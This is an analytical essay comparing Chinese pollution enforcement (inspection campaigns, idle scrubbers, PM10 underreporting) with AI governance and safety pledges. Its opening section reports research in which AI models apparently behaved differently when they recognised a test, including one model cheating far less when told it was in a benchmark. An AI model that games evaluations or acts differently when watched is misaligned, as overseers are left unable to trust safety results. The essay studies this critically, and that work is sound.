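Recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, which is what Anthropic asks of its Claude models. Evidence suggests that some do not. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. A second AI model judged whether the tested model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found clear signs of this in 43 percent of the transcripts for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about how the choices had changed, or by how much. A model that recognized a test might behave better than usual, or it might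 take a risk because it believed nothing real was at stake.

In an experiment by the researcher peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts when placed in an artificial environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice called the results very tentative.

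If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could run a safety test and report the 7 percent cheating rate in good faith, while the model cheated almost five times as often in ordinary use. A higher penalty for lying would not help, because the developer would believe the report.

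## Campaigns and selective enforcement

Chinese coal plants have also polluted less while under inspection. In 2016 and 2017 the central government sent inspectors to each province for about a month. Sulfur dioxide around the plants fell during the visits and rose again after the inspectors left.

In campaign-style enforcement, the government orders a short, intense drive and enforces its rules weakly before and after. This makes enforcement selective, because it depends on timing. A company that breaks a pollution limit during an inspection may have to close, while one that breaks the same limit six months later may go unpunished.

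### A month with the inspectors

China's leaders approved the central environmental inspections in July 2015 and tried them out in Hebei that winter. Four more batches covered the rest of the 31 provinces between July 2016 and September 2017, according to *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Serving or recently retired leaders of provincial or ministerial rank headed the teams, so a mayor could not easily ignore them.

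Karplus and Wu (2020) explain in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* that a province learned the details of its inspection no more than six weeks ahead. When the inspectors arrived, they met officials, read files, visited factories unannounced and opened hotlines and mailboxes for complaints. They passed the complaints to the city's environmental bureau and oversaw its response. A polluting company could face a fine, legal action or an order to close, and the authorities could also punish the officials responsible for it.

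The inspectors published their results in local newspapers and sent the province a report. Local governments then had 30 days to draft a plan that answered every finding and send it to the State Council for approval.

Over the whole first round, people filed more than 135,000 complaints. The authorities punished over 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable. Fines came to about 1.43 billion yuan, or roughly 49,000 yuan (under $8,000) per punished company. A large power plant could easily afford that, so its managers probably worried more about closure or detention.

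The complaints ranged from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters and were a poor guide to the worst polluters, since residents can see barbecue smoke but not sulfur dioxide. In the doctoral thesis *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu found that residents could not identify the plants that had polluted most before the inspections.

### The scrubbers went on, then off

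Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, using readings from the air monitor nearest each plant. Every province was due for an inspection, but none could predict when, so the researchers could compare plants in inspected cities with similar plants elsewhere.

| Period | Sulfur dioxide near the plants | Electricity output, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Down 25–27% | Down 3–7% |
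| Following months | Gradually rising | Up 3–6% on the level before the inspection, for nearly six months |
| 24–36 weeks after they left | No different from before the inspection | Not reported separately |

(The sulfur figures are in log points. In ordinary terms, the fall was about 22 to 24 percent.)

In the final version of the study, published in 2023, the two researchers estimated a larger fall of 25 to 52 percent, followed by a reversion of 54 to 62 percent. If the second range is the share of the improvement that disappeared, most of the improvement was still temporary, but 38 to 46 percent of it lasted, compared with none in the 2020 version.

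Most of the drop in sulfur dioxide probably came from plants running their scrubbers properly. About 80 percent of the plants already had scrubbers, and output fell too little to explain the drop. Karplus and Wu estimated output from nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with the amount of electricity a plant generates, using only plants without equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin, which gave managers a good reason to switch it off again. The higher output afterwards suggests that plants also made up for lost production.

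After the inspectors left, plants owned by the national or provincial government relapsed faster than those under the city government. There was no such difference during the inspections. The national and provincial plants outranked the city officials who had to police them once the inspections ended.

After an inspection, Beijing could see the relapse in the readings from its automatic monitors. The problem was that nobody with enough authority acted on them.

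Feng and colleagues were more optimistic. In 285 cities, they found that inspections improved the air quality index by about 2.7 points, against an average of 79.5, and that some improvement in PM10 and sulfur dioxide lasted. But the immediate effect was barely distinguishable from chance, and they estimated it by fitting a very flexible curve to the trend, a method that can create a jump where none exists. Their curve also showed pollution rising again in the years after the inspections. The evidence from power plants is more convincing on sulfur dioxide because it is based on changes in the air near particular polluters, although lasting improvements may have occurred elsewhere.

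Wu found that a second visit had less effect than the first, apparently because plants had learned how serious the campaign was. Where pollution had returned to its old level after the first visit, residents filed fewer complaints about the air during the second. When the second full round began in 2019, inspectors also directly examined two companies owned by the central government, and Wu found that such attention may make a visit's effect last longer.

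### Power cuts before the deadline

Local officials also run their own campaigns, especially when a target is due. *Command without control*, a study of China's environmental targets, lists such "cyclical behaviour" among the system's flaws.

The best-known example came at the end of the 2006–2010 plan, which required China to cut energy intensity by about 20 percent. Several local governments that had fallen behind cut off electricity to factories. In Anping, a county in Hebei, the power cuts also affected homes, traffic lights and a hospital. Some factories kept running on diesel generators.

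Cutting power to homes helps officials meet this target because homes use energy while adding little to recorded output. Suppose a county uses 100 units of energy, 10 of them in homes, to produce 100 units of output. If officials halve the supply to homes, energy use per unit of output falls from 1 to 0.95. That 5% drop is a quarter of the county's five-year target, achieved without making any factory more efficient.

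Higher authorities have also pushed cities into sudden closures. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* recounts that city leaders ordered 57 large factories to stop production five days later. The authorities cut the power to an entire industrial park at midnight without notice. Factories that regulators had found compliant had to close too. The city then ordered 412 more factories to reduce output.

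The orders lasted for months, until a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift them. A senior official estimated that the orders had eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. PM2.5 fell by 25 percent between January and May. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, since the air in northern China is usually worst in winter.

In 2018 the environment ministry banned local governments from closing every firm in an area just to satisfy inspectors. The ban is difficult to enforce because Beijing can check whether a whole industrial park has shut down much more easily than whether a mayor has closed the right factories. Officials resort to blanket closures for the same reason.

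### Why Beijing keeps using campaigns

One view is that campaigns are a symptom of weak routine enforcement. The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij has studied campaigns and routine enforcement together since at least 2006, when *Implementation of Chinese Environmental Law* appeared. *Centralizing trends and pollution law enforcement in China*, which he later wrote with Zhu and others, found that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as Beijing took more control, but with only minor effects on pollution. Enforcement was also much stronger in richer, more urban areas. On this view, a campaign can frighten polluters for a while, but regulators still need staff, money and legal backing for routine enforcement after it ends.

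Van der Kamp sees blanket closures, which she calls "blunt force regulation", as the central government's answer to a principal-agent problem. If Beijing tells a mayor to enforce emission limits, it has to check many factories over a long period to find out whether the mayor obeyed. An order to close every factory in an industry leaves the mayor no discretion to abuse, and Beijing can check compliance once. Between 2010 and 2015, such measures affected thousands of factories in 269 of China's 287 larger cities, and van der Kamp found that they reduced pollution more than conventional regulation did.

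She does not recommend them. Blanket closures punish companies that obey the law, which gives the others less reason to start. Suppose pollution controls cost a factory 10 and being closed would cost it 50. If the authorities close 40 percent of polluting factories and leave clean ones alone, the controls save the factory an expected loss of

0.4 × 50 = 20

and are worth buying. If the authorities close 40 percent of all factories regardless, the controls save nothing. After one crackdown, van der Kamp met a factory owner who refused to move to a "cleaner" industrial park because he doubted that it would protect him from the next one.

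The two scholars agree that routine enforcement is weak but disagree mainly about why. Van der Kamp doubts that money is the main problem, because the Chinese state is rich and has steadily hired more environmental staff. She blames Beijing's lack of control over local officials. But some of her own evidence suggests that money matters, since higher authorities ordered closures more often in places with few resources for enforcement. Both problems probably matter, because a mayor can more easily pressure a poorly funded bureau.

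Campaigns can also help local and central officials avoid blame. When inspectors find one company breaking the law, they may ask which regulator let it happen. In an interview with Goron (2023), in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, van der Kamp explained that closing every company avoids this question, which lets local officials cover up past failures. Karplus and Wu suggest that the central government may also have used the inspections to show that it was making an effort and to shift blame for dirty air onto local governments.

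### What 5.61 million deletions measure

The CAC uses campaigns to enforce its AI rules as well. It launched one against the misuse of AI in April 2025 and another in 2026, both in its long-running Qinglang ("clear and bright") series. These campaigns check, among other things, whether AI services have completed their filings and labelled their content. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) notes that the police run a parallel series aimed mainly at people who use AI to spread fake news, and that it is unclear how the police and the CAC coordinate.

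The CAC reported clearing 960,000 items in two months of the 2025 campaign. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports much larger figures for 2026: by 2 September, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. They targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors, but not catastrophic risks, which China's testing standard also leaves out.

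The tally shows that officials and platforms were busy. It does not show whether people using the Chinese internet became any safer, because the number of removals depends on both how much unlawful content people post and how much of it the authorities find. These invented figures show how misleading the count can be:

| Situation | Unlawful items posted | Share found | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
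| Starting point | 10 million | 10% | 1 million | 9 million |
| Detection improves | 10 million | 50% | 5 million | 5 million |
| Misuse grows | 50 million | 10% | 5 million | 45 million |
| Detection improves and deters people | 2 million | 50% | 1 million | 1 million |

Five million removals could result from a real improvement or from a fivefold increase in misuse. The best outcome, in the last row, has the same number of removals as the starting point, so an official scored on removals would have no reason to aim for it. The official could also raise the count by deleting harmless posts.

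The count also depends on what officials include. Rednote, a social media app, dealt with over 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026, about 16 times the CAC's national tally. Qian attributes this partly to commercial interest, since automated accounts spoil an app that people use to connect. The totals are also small compared with the amount of new material. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so 5.61 million items would equal about 4 percent of one day's videos.

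To measure safety, a regulator could draw a random sample of posts every month, have people examine them carefully and estimate the share that break the rules. That share should fall if enforcement works. This would be difficult for AI content because reviewers cannot always tell what is AI-generated. Commercial detectors correctly judged 91 percent of fully AI-generated images, but only 55 percent of real images that AI had partly altered. China has no binding standard for how much AI-generated content a platform must detect.

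Methods also differed between regions. Beijing's regulators told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed platforms to audit themselves and published explanations of AI risks for the public. Either approach could be sensible, but self-audits rely on companies to report their own failures, and the number of deletions cannot show which city's approach worked better.

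A campaign could also have the same temporary effect on chatbots as on coal plants. A company can tighten a chatbot's filters when a campaign begins and loosen them when it ends, which is cheaper than switching a scrubber on and off. Researchers could check for this by sending the same requests to several chatbots every week and looking for changes around the campaign's dates.

### Penalties for missing labels

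In April 2026, more than seven months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC announced penalties against three platforms. BowerGroupAsia's *AI-Generated Content Labeling* describes this as one of the first notable public actions under the rules. All three platforms belonged to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026) names them as the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. By mid-May the regulator had expanded its enforcement of the rules, according to Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026).

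Penalizing ByteDance was a warning to smaller companies, but in early June Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat. Some users had removed the labels with tools sold openly online or by taking a screenshot, which strips out the hidden label. Jimeng gave paying customers images without a visible watermark. The rules allow this if the customer asks for it and the company keeps records and leaves the hidden label in place.

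At the same time, platforms wrongly flagged human work as AI-generated. Some digital artists began livestreaming their drawing process to prove that they were not using AI. A platform that fears the next campaign can protect itself by flagging anything doubtful, but this harms artists whose work is wrongly flagged.

Qian concludes that regulators tolerate some violations and use recurring campaigns to keep them within limits. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, was more critical in its 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China. The report called enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry campaign-style, "selective and uneven", according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China.

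The labelling cases fit that description but do not prove it, because the offenders' situations may have differed. A video on WeChat may be unlabelled because a user removed the label and the platform didn't notice, which is a different failing from an AI service not attaching one. To settle this, researchers would need to know which violations the CAC found but chose not to punish, which it does not publish.

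### Do officials protect AI companies?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules are much friendlier to the industry than they look. In her view, the rules on generative AI do little to protect the public. She argues that their main purpose is to signal government support for the industry and to coordinate ministries, companies and local governments behind its growth.

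Zhang argues that the Chinese government has too many interests in AI to regulate it strictly. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports made it more anxious to keep up, and a weak economy made growth more urgent. AI had also not yet caused harm serious enough to threaten political stability. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk that regulation will lag behind the technology until there is an accident or even a disaster.

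Zhang's own paper contains some of the evidence against this view. She notes that China was the first country to require a safety assessment before a company launches a public chatbot. In 2018 the authorities had Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, temporarily removed from app stores over inappropriate content. In 2023 Apple removed over a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the new rules took effect. Zhang also wrote her paper in 2024, before the labelling rules and the AI campaigns.

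These cases don't refute her, because nearly all of them concern what the public can read or watch, and a government could be strict about that and lenient about everything else. Enforcement may also change over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese policy shifts between control and growth, depending on how the country sees its technological and economic position. If this is right, companies can expect stricter enforcement when China feels confident and more leniency when it fears falling behind. An AI safety target introduced in a strict period might then remain official policy in a later period when nobody wanted to enforce it.

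Local governments have their own reasons to be lenient. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on an earlier Concordia AI report, Ng identified six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or more general AI. These policies mainly promoted development, though some provisions dealt with safety testing. Less developed provinces may depend heavily on a few companies or facilities. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites iFlytek, an AI company in Anhui, and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou as examples. It describes a hypothetical case in which local officials help a favoured laboratory to adjust its safety assessments, filter what regulators see and delay inspections.

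That scenario is a prediction, and the essay gives no example of it. The best evidence that it could happen is Qian's report that some provincial offices handle filings more rigorously than others. But a lenient province cannot approve a chatbot without the CAC. The penalties against ByteDance also show that size does not always protect a company from the national regulator.

The power plants that relapsed fastest were those whose owners were more powerful than the city, rather than those the city controlled. A provincial cyberspace office might face the same difficulty with an AI company that national leaders regard as vital to competition with the United States. Even officials who were not corrupt and had no wish to protect the company might hesitate to delay its next model because they doubted that Beijing would support them.

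Researchers could look for lenient provinces by giving the same dangerous requests to chatbots that passed through different provincial offices. If one province's chatbots consistently did worse, its office might be protecting local companies, or those companies might be less skilled at making models safe.

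## Compliance on paper

Many Chinese power plants often left their scrubbers off until 2007, when the government changed what it paid for and what it measured. A plant that switches on its scrubber for inspectors still cleans the air for a month, but compliance on paper may not bring even that temporary benefit.

### Buying a scrubber and leaving it off

Power plants bought scrubbers quickly under the 2006–2010 plan. In *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers*, Xu, Williams and Socolow (2009) calculated that the plants added more than 100,000 megawatts of scrubber capacity in 2006 and again in 2007. Each year's addition matched the total American capacity, which had taken three decades to build. By the end of 2007, 48 percent of China's coal power capacity had scrubbers.

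The scrubbers were real. A plant had to run each one for 168 hours without a break before registering it, and a public dataset listed 712 projects by plant, so it would have been hard to report one that didn't exist. But in April 2007, after field inspections, the national environmental regulator announced that fewer than 40 percent of scrubbers were officially ready and running reliably.

Some plants also lied about how often they ran their scrubbers. In Jiangsu, a coastal province with a relatively good environmental record, plants reported running them more than 90 percent of the time. Later official checks put the figure at about 60 percent for 2006 and the first half of 2007, according to Xu's *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China*. The authorities probably worked out the running time from the plants' supplies, since a running scrubber uses limestone and electricity and produces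 gypsum.

Managers could easily prepare for an inspection. Many plants could bring an idle scrubber up to full power in half an hour, and plants often kept some low-sulfur coal on site. Many scrubbers also had a bypass duct, meant for breakdowns, that let exhaust gas skip treatment. In 2008 the authorities caught three plants that had capped the sulfur dioxide readings their monitors could report.

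Some managers never intended to run their scrubbers, so they understated the sulfur in their coal to get smaller, cheaper ones. A few plants later had to rebuild the absorber tower, the most expensive part of the scrubber.

### When running the scrubber became cheaper

Running a scrubber cost between $1.8 and $4.1 per megawatt-hour at the plants where Xu collected figures. A plant that left it off saved this money. If the authorities caught the plant, it had to pay a fee for the sulfur dioxide it released, return any bonus it had received for clean electricity, and pay any fine. A manager who cared only about money would therefore run the scrubber if

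chance of being caught > running cost ÷ (fee + bonus + fine)

Take a plant that burns low-sulfur coal and spends $2.2 per megawatt-hour on its scrubber, which is close to Xu's figures for such plants:

| Policy | Cost if caught, per megawatt-hour | Chance of being caught that makes running worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution fee only | $0.7 | None: paying the fee is always cheaper |
| Fee and bonus | $2.9 | Above 76% |
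| Fee, bonus and the 2007 fine | $13.9 | Above 16% |

In June 2006, the government extended the bonus, a higher electricity price, to all plants with scrubbers. The fine was five times the bonus and applied when a scrubber ran less than 80 percent of the time. From July 2007, plants also had to install continuous monitors and send the readings to the government in real time.

In Jiangsu, scrubbers ran 62 percent of the time in May 2007 and 97 percent in July, according to Xu and colleagues. Use could rise that fast because the scrubbers were already installed. The July figure came from the new monitors, which Xu's interviewees did not fully trust, but Stoerk's satellite data show that sulfur dioxide fell over the whole plan period. Other provinces may have changed more slowly, since MIT researchers still found apparently idle scrubbers in 2008.

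The government imposed the full fine on only seven plants in 2008 and five in 2009. This could mean that few plants were still cheating, or that inspectors missed most of those that were. Xu notes elsewhere that all of China's scrubbers were at just 503 power plants at the end of 2009, so inspectors could at least visit often.

Another reason for the change was that managers caught cheating could lose their jobs. Almost all the plants belonged to the state, and one interviewee told Xu that "the money is not theirs, but the positions are". Xu visited a plant that had shut down one of its generating systems for several weeks rather than run it with a broken scrubber. The plant was so profitable that it would have earned more by running the system, even if it was certain to be caught.

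*Sulfur dioxide control in China* (Schreifels, Fu and Wilson, 2012) attributes the fall in emissions under the plan to six factors, including better verification, political accountability, financial incentives and a shorter list of targets. The government changed several of these at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

AI companies can also have a safeguard that is not switched on. Anthropic had bioweapon filters throughout the period when they did not cover 133 million contractor chats, although nothing suggests that the company left them off to save money. If a regulator had asked only whether Anthropic had such filters, the company could truthfully have answered yes. The regulator would have learned more from a log of the share of conversations the filters checked, which is the equivalent of a scrubber's running hours.

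### A bureau that could not close a factory

The managers of idle scrubbers could have run them. Some regulators work hard but lack the power to achieve much.

In 2013, the political scientist Iza Ding began a five-month stay in the environmental bureau of a rich coastal city she calls Lakeville, which she had chosen as her example of good enforcement. In *The performative state of China's environmental governance*, a China Project interview about her 2022 book, Ding describes highly qualified staff who carried tablets linked to a central database. But only the city or a higher government could close a factory or impose a large fine. Residents still blamed the bureau for dirty air, and its staff could lose their jobs if they seemed unresponsive.

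So they concentrated on seeming responsive. They served tea to people who came to complain, and kept callers on the phone until they were satisfied, even when the subject was the caller's marriage. Arantes's *The Performative State*, a review of the book, mentions night-time inspections and long hours of overtime. Ding calls this "performative governance", the use of "visual, verbal, and gestural symbols of good governance" to impress the public. She expects it when officials have little capacity, which includes legal authority as well as staff and money, but face strong public scrutiny:

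| | Weak public scrutiny | Strong public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | Inert: officials do little | Performative: officials show concern but cannot solve the problem |
| **High capacity** | Paternalistic: officials use their power as they like, for good or ill | Substantive: officials solve the problem |

Outsiders can easily mistake a show of effort for effective regulation. In another review, *The Performative State*, Owen (2023) notes that Ding needed months inside the bureau to conclude that its intensive monitoring did very little for air quality. A superior who counted inspections made and calls answered would probably have given Lakeville a high score. Ding also found that online coverage of such efforts slightly improved people's opinion of their local bureau.

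Her evidence on daily work comes from one bureau, and she says environmental bureaus have gained some power since a government reorganization in 2018. She also distinguishes performative governance from "formalism", the Party's term for putting form above substance. A formalist official may fill in forms that no citizen sees. Lakeville's staff performed for the public, whereas an official with a scorecard mainly has to satisfy a superior.

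### Half a point for a missing report

Putuo, a district of Shanghai, publishes such a scorecard. Shanghai Putuo District Work Safety Committee's *普陀区2024年度安全生产、灾害防治和消防安全绩效考核工作方案* (2024) explains how the district assessed its departments and neighbourhoods on work safety, fire safety and disaster prevention. The results fed into the appraisal of their leaders. Each department could earn up to 100 points, and the Shanghai Putuo District government listed the deductions in detail. Some of them were:

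| Failure by a department | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Not studying the national leader's latest safety instructions | 0.5 |
| Not sending in a report after a work-safety publicity event | 0.5 |
| Not submitting accurate statistics on time | 0.5 |
| Not running regular emergency drills | 1 |
| Not having an emergency plan for fog, heat or lightning | 1 for each plan |
| Not fixing a problem that inspectors found | 2 |
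| Accident deaths not falling 5% below the average of the previous three years | 0.5 |
| Accident deaths rising 20% or more above that average | 2.5 in total |
| A major accident | 25, and an automatic grade of "poor" |

A department without its three weather plans would lose 3 points, more than it would lose if accident deaths in its field rose by 30 percent. That comparison slightly understates the penalty for accidents, because the district also deducted points for some of them under a separate indicator. A single disaster would also outweigh any number of missing reports, but in a year without one, the paperwork mattered a great deal.

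Plans, drills, contact lists, publicity and emergency supplies made up 28 of the 100 points. A department could earn most of these with documents, though it also needed some real supplies. Most of the other points depended on both paperwork and things an inspector could see, such as at least one charging socket for every two electric bikes.

Some of the paperwork is useful. Fire drills make people more likely to escape a burning building, and an up-to-date contact list saves time in an emergency. The district knew the risk of paper compliance and told assessors to avoid formalism and make unannounced visits. But departments began the annual assessment by scoring themselves and submitting the results on stamped paper, and only about 30 percent of them could receive the top grade. If most departments had complete files, one missing report could keep a department from getting that grade.

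National rules give leaders another reason to keep their files complete. Under *地方党政领导干部安全生产责任制规定*, in force since April 2018, local leaders held responsible for an accident cannot be promoted for a set period. But leaders are not held responsible if investigators confirm that they fully performed a list of duties and carried out Party and government instructions. The duties include putting safety on the Party committee's agenda, drawing up annual task lists and setting aside money for safety.

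This exemption is reasonable, because even careful leaders can have accidents, and they would have more reason to hide them if they expected punishment regardless. But meeting minutes and task lists are much easier to produce as proof than years of careful supervision.

### What an AI version would reward

A city could easily adapt the Putuo scorecard to AI. It might deduct half a point if a company held no AI safety training or kept no list of its high-risk models, and a full point if it had no emergency plan. A company could then earn nearly full marks without testing whether its model helps people write malware. The check for backdoors in China's generative AI standard already works much like this.

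A chatbot can now write a convincing emergency plan in a minute, so such a plan is poor evidence that anyone has thought about an emergency.

Assessors would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. In Jiangsu, that evidence was limestone. For an AI company, it could be the raw results of thousands of safety tests, the computing bill for running them, or a record of models delayed or changed because of the results. A company could fake these too, but an assessor could rerun a sample of the tests.

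The city would also have to be careful about how it scored problems that companies found in their own models. Putuo deducted points for serious hazards that higher-level inspectors discovered, but not for those that a department found and fixed itself. If an AI scorecard penalized a company for every dangerous ability it discovered, the company would get a better score by not testing for them.

### Safety frameworks that nobody published

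Leading AI companies' closest equivalent to these scorecards is a set of voluntary commitments, several of which involve producing a document or setting up an office. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies were to explain how they would assess severe risks and which risks they considered intolerable. According to MLex (2025), they also agreed not to develop or release a model, in extreme circumstances, if they could not make it safe enough.

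Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organizers had approached others and that those companies' absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in early February 2025, days before the deadline.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 companies that eventually signed the commitments and 12 that had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three Chinese signatories among those that had not published one, along with Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after a Shanghai conference in July 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and called compliance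 worldwide "patchy".

These companies had not complied even on paper, which anyone could discover by looking for their frameworks. It is much harder to check whether a company that did publish a framework would hold back a profitable model. But a published framework lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with it. METR could criticize Anthropic's reasoning about its research threshold partly because Anthropic had set one.

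### Seventeen Chinese companies and one pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate pledge published by an industry alliance under the think tank CAICT. AI Frontiers describes it as closely modelled on the Seoul commitments. The signatories' names were public, but the pledge did not by itself show what each company was doing about severe risks.

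Companies reaffirmed the pledge at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, in a version that put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing risks from the most advanced models. DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was not among them. Its absence could reflect a change of mind about safety, but there could also be other reasons, and its original signature doesn't prove that it had kept its promises.

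The most detailed Chinese framework for managing severe risks came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, working with Concordia AI. The two also released test results for various Chinese and foreign models. Outsiders can examine the methods and try to repeat the tests. This is progress, but it does not show that the 17 companies follow the same process.

No Chinese body was clearly responsible for checking compliance. The second version of the pledge came out under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Some of its member institutions, including CAICT, did test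 models, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

### Safety teams due by New Year

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This pledge, the newest in the United States, is part of a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

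Anyone can check whether a company has announced a team. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already employ people who work on safety, so they could probably comply by renaming an existing group. An announcement also would not show whether the team sees a model before its release or can delay that release.

Ding's theory was about government offices, but her conditions could easily apply to AI companies, which are under strong public scrutiny. If their safety teams cannot stop a release, she would presumably expect the teams to hold meetings, publish reports and answer questions politely, much as Lakeville's staff did. A team that can stop a release could do the same things and also make models safer. To tell the two kinds of team apart, an outsider would need to know whom a team reports to, how much computing power it has for tests, and what happened the last time it objected to a release.

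The government could require companies to disclose this. It plans to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the safety teams are due. Companies therefore have to create the teams without knowing what the government will expect the teams to do.

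## What automatic and centrally run monitoring changed

Safety plans and self-written test reports make a government rely on the people it is judging. China's air-quality targets had the same weakness until the government connected city monitoring stations directly to Beijing, mostly between 2012 and 2014. Reported PM10 rose by about a third almost immediately.

### What local staff no longer handled

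A monitoring station pumps in air through an inlet that keeps out particles above a certain size. Smaller particles collect on a filter, and an instrument measures their mass, often from how much radiation they block. The concentration is that mass divided by the volume of air.

Many Chinese cities already had such instruments. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what changed when the government automated the stations. Their working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), explains that the government kept the same equipment and method for PM10. It mainly changed what happened to a reading afterwards:

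| Step | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the readings | The local bureau collects and submits them | The station sends them in real time |
| Hours needed for a daily PM10 average | At least 12 | At least 20 |
| Checking | The central authority accepts the figures without validation | Software raises an alert when nearby stations disagree |
| Publishing | An air pollution index | Hourly concentrations of each pollutant |
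| Maintaining the station | The local bureau | The local bureau, until late 2016 |

The rule on hours closed most of a loophole. Suppose PM10 is 80 micrograms per cubic metre for half the day and 200 for the other half, so the true average is 140. Under the old rule, a bureau could blame faulty equipment for the 12 dirty hours and report 80. Under the new one, it could drop only four of them, which gives

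((12 × 80) + (8 × 200)) ÷ 20 = 128

Automation did not protect the inlet, however. Anyone with a key to the station could still put cotton in the sampler.

### Reported PM10 jumped overnight

Greenstone and colleagues used news reports to find the exact day each city switched to automatic monitoring. They studied 654 stations in 123 cities. They left out the last 177 cities to join the network because they had new stations and no earlier daily data.

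The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one trend to the readings before the switch and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the two on the day of the switch. They also adjusted for weather, season and lasting differences between stations.

The gap was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That is 35 percent of the average reading after the switch, which was 99.5.

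The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched at the government's deadline. A city could have hidden its past underreporting by switching just as its air was improving for seasonal reasons, but these cities probably did not choose their date for this purpose.

The increase in reported PM10 also lasted. Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that switched to automatic monitoring on 1 January 2013 with cities that switched a year later. Over the following year, reported PM10 in the first group stayed roughly 24 to 32 percent higher than expected from the comparison.

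### Why the jump measures underreporting

Reported pollution rose by a third when cities' monitors began reporting to Beijing, but the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier. Satellite data, adjusted for season and weather, showed no jump at the switch, and neither did readings from American diplomatic buildings in five cities.

Data on the other pollutants also suggest that officials deliberately underreported PM10. They had little reason to lower the figures for nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. When monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change. The suspicious cluster of PM10 readings just below the official cut-offs disappeared after automation.

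Stricter rules on missing hours of data could have raised the averages even if no one had lied before. Greenstone and colleagues tested this and found that the new rules alone could not have produced the jump.

The jump captures only the underreporting that stopped on the day of the switch. It misses any tampering with samplers that continued, and it reveals little about how much cities had underreported years earlier. To estimate the average error, the researchers trained a neural network on the relationship between PM10, satellite data and weather after automation, then used it to work out what cities should have reported before. The corrected average was 29 percent higher than the reported one, so cities had been reporting about 78 percent of their PM10.

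### Poorer and dirtier cities hid more

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the change after automation for each of 74 cities. Reported PM10 rose in more than 70 percent of them. The rise was statistically significant in 33 cities, while about two would be expected by chance. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) shows an average jump of 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter. In the working paper, 12 cities had jumps of more than 75.

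Richer cities underreported less, and cities with dirtier air underreported more. This fits the simple model of misreporting, because a city with dirtier air has more pollution to hide and probably a harder target to meet. The old data were therefore least reliable where people most needed them. Underreporting showed no clear link with a city's record of corruption convictions, and the characteristics of a city explained more of it than those of its leaders.

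People changed their behaviour when they got better information. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Such searches closely tracked purchases where later sales data were available. Cities also publicized air pollution more at the time, so some people may have responded to the publicity rather than to the higher readings.

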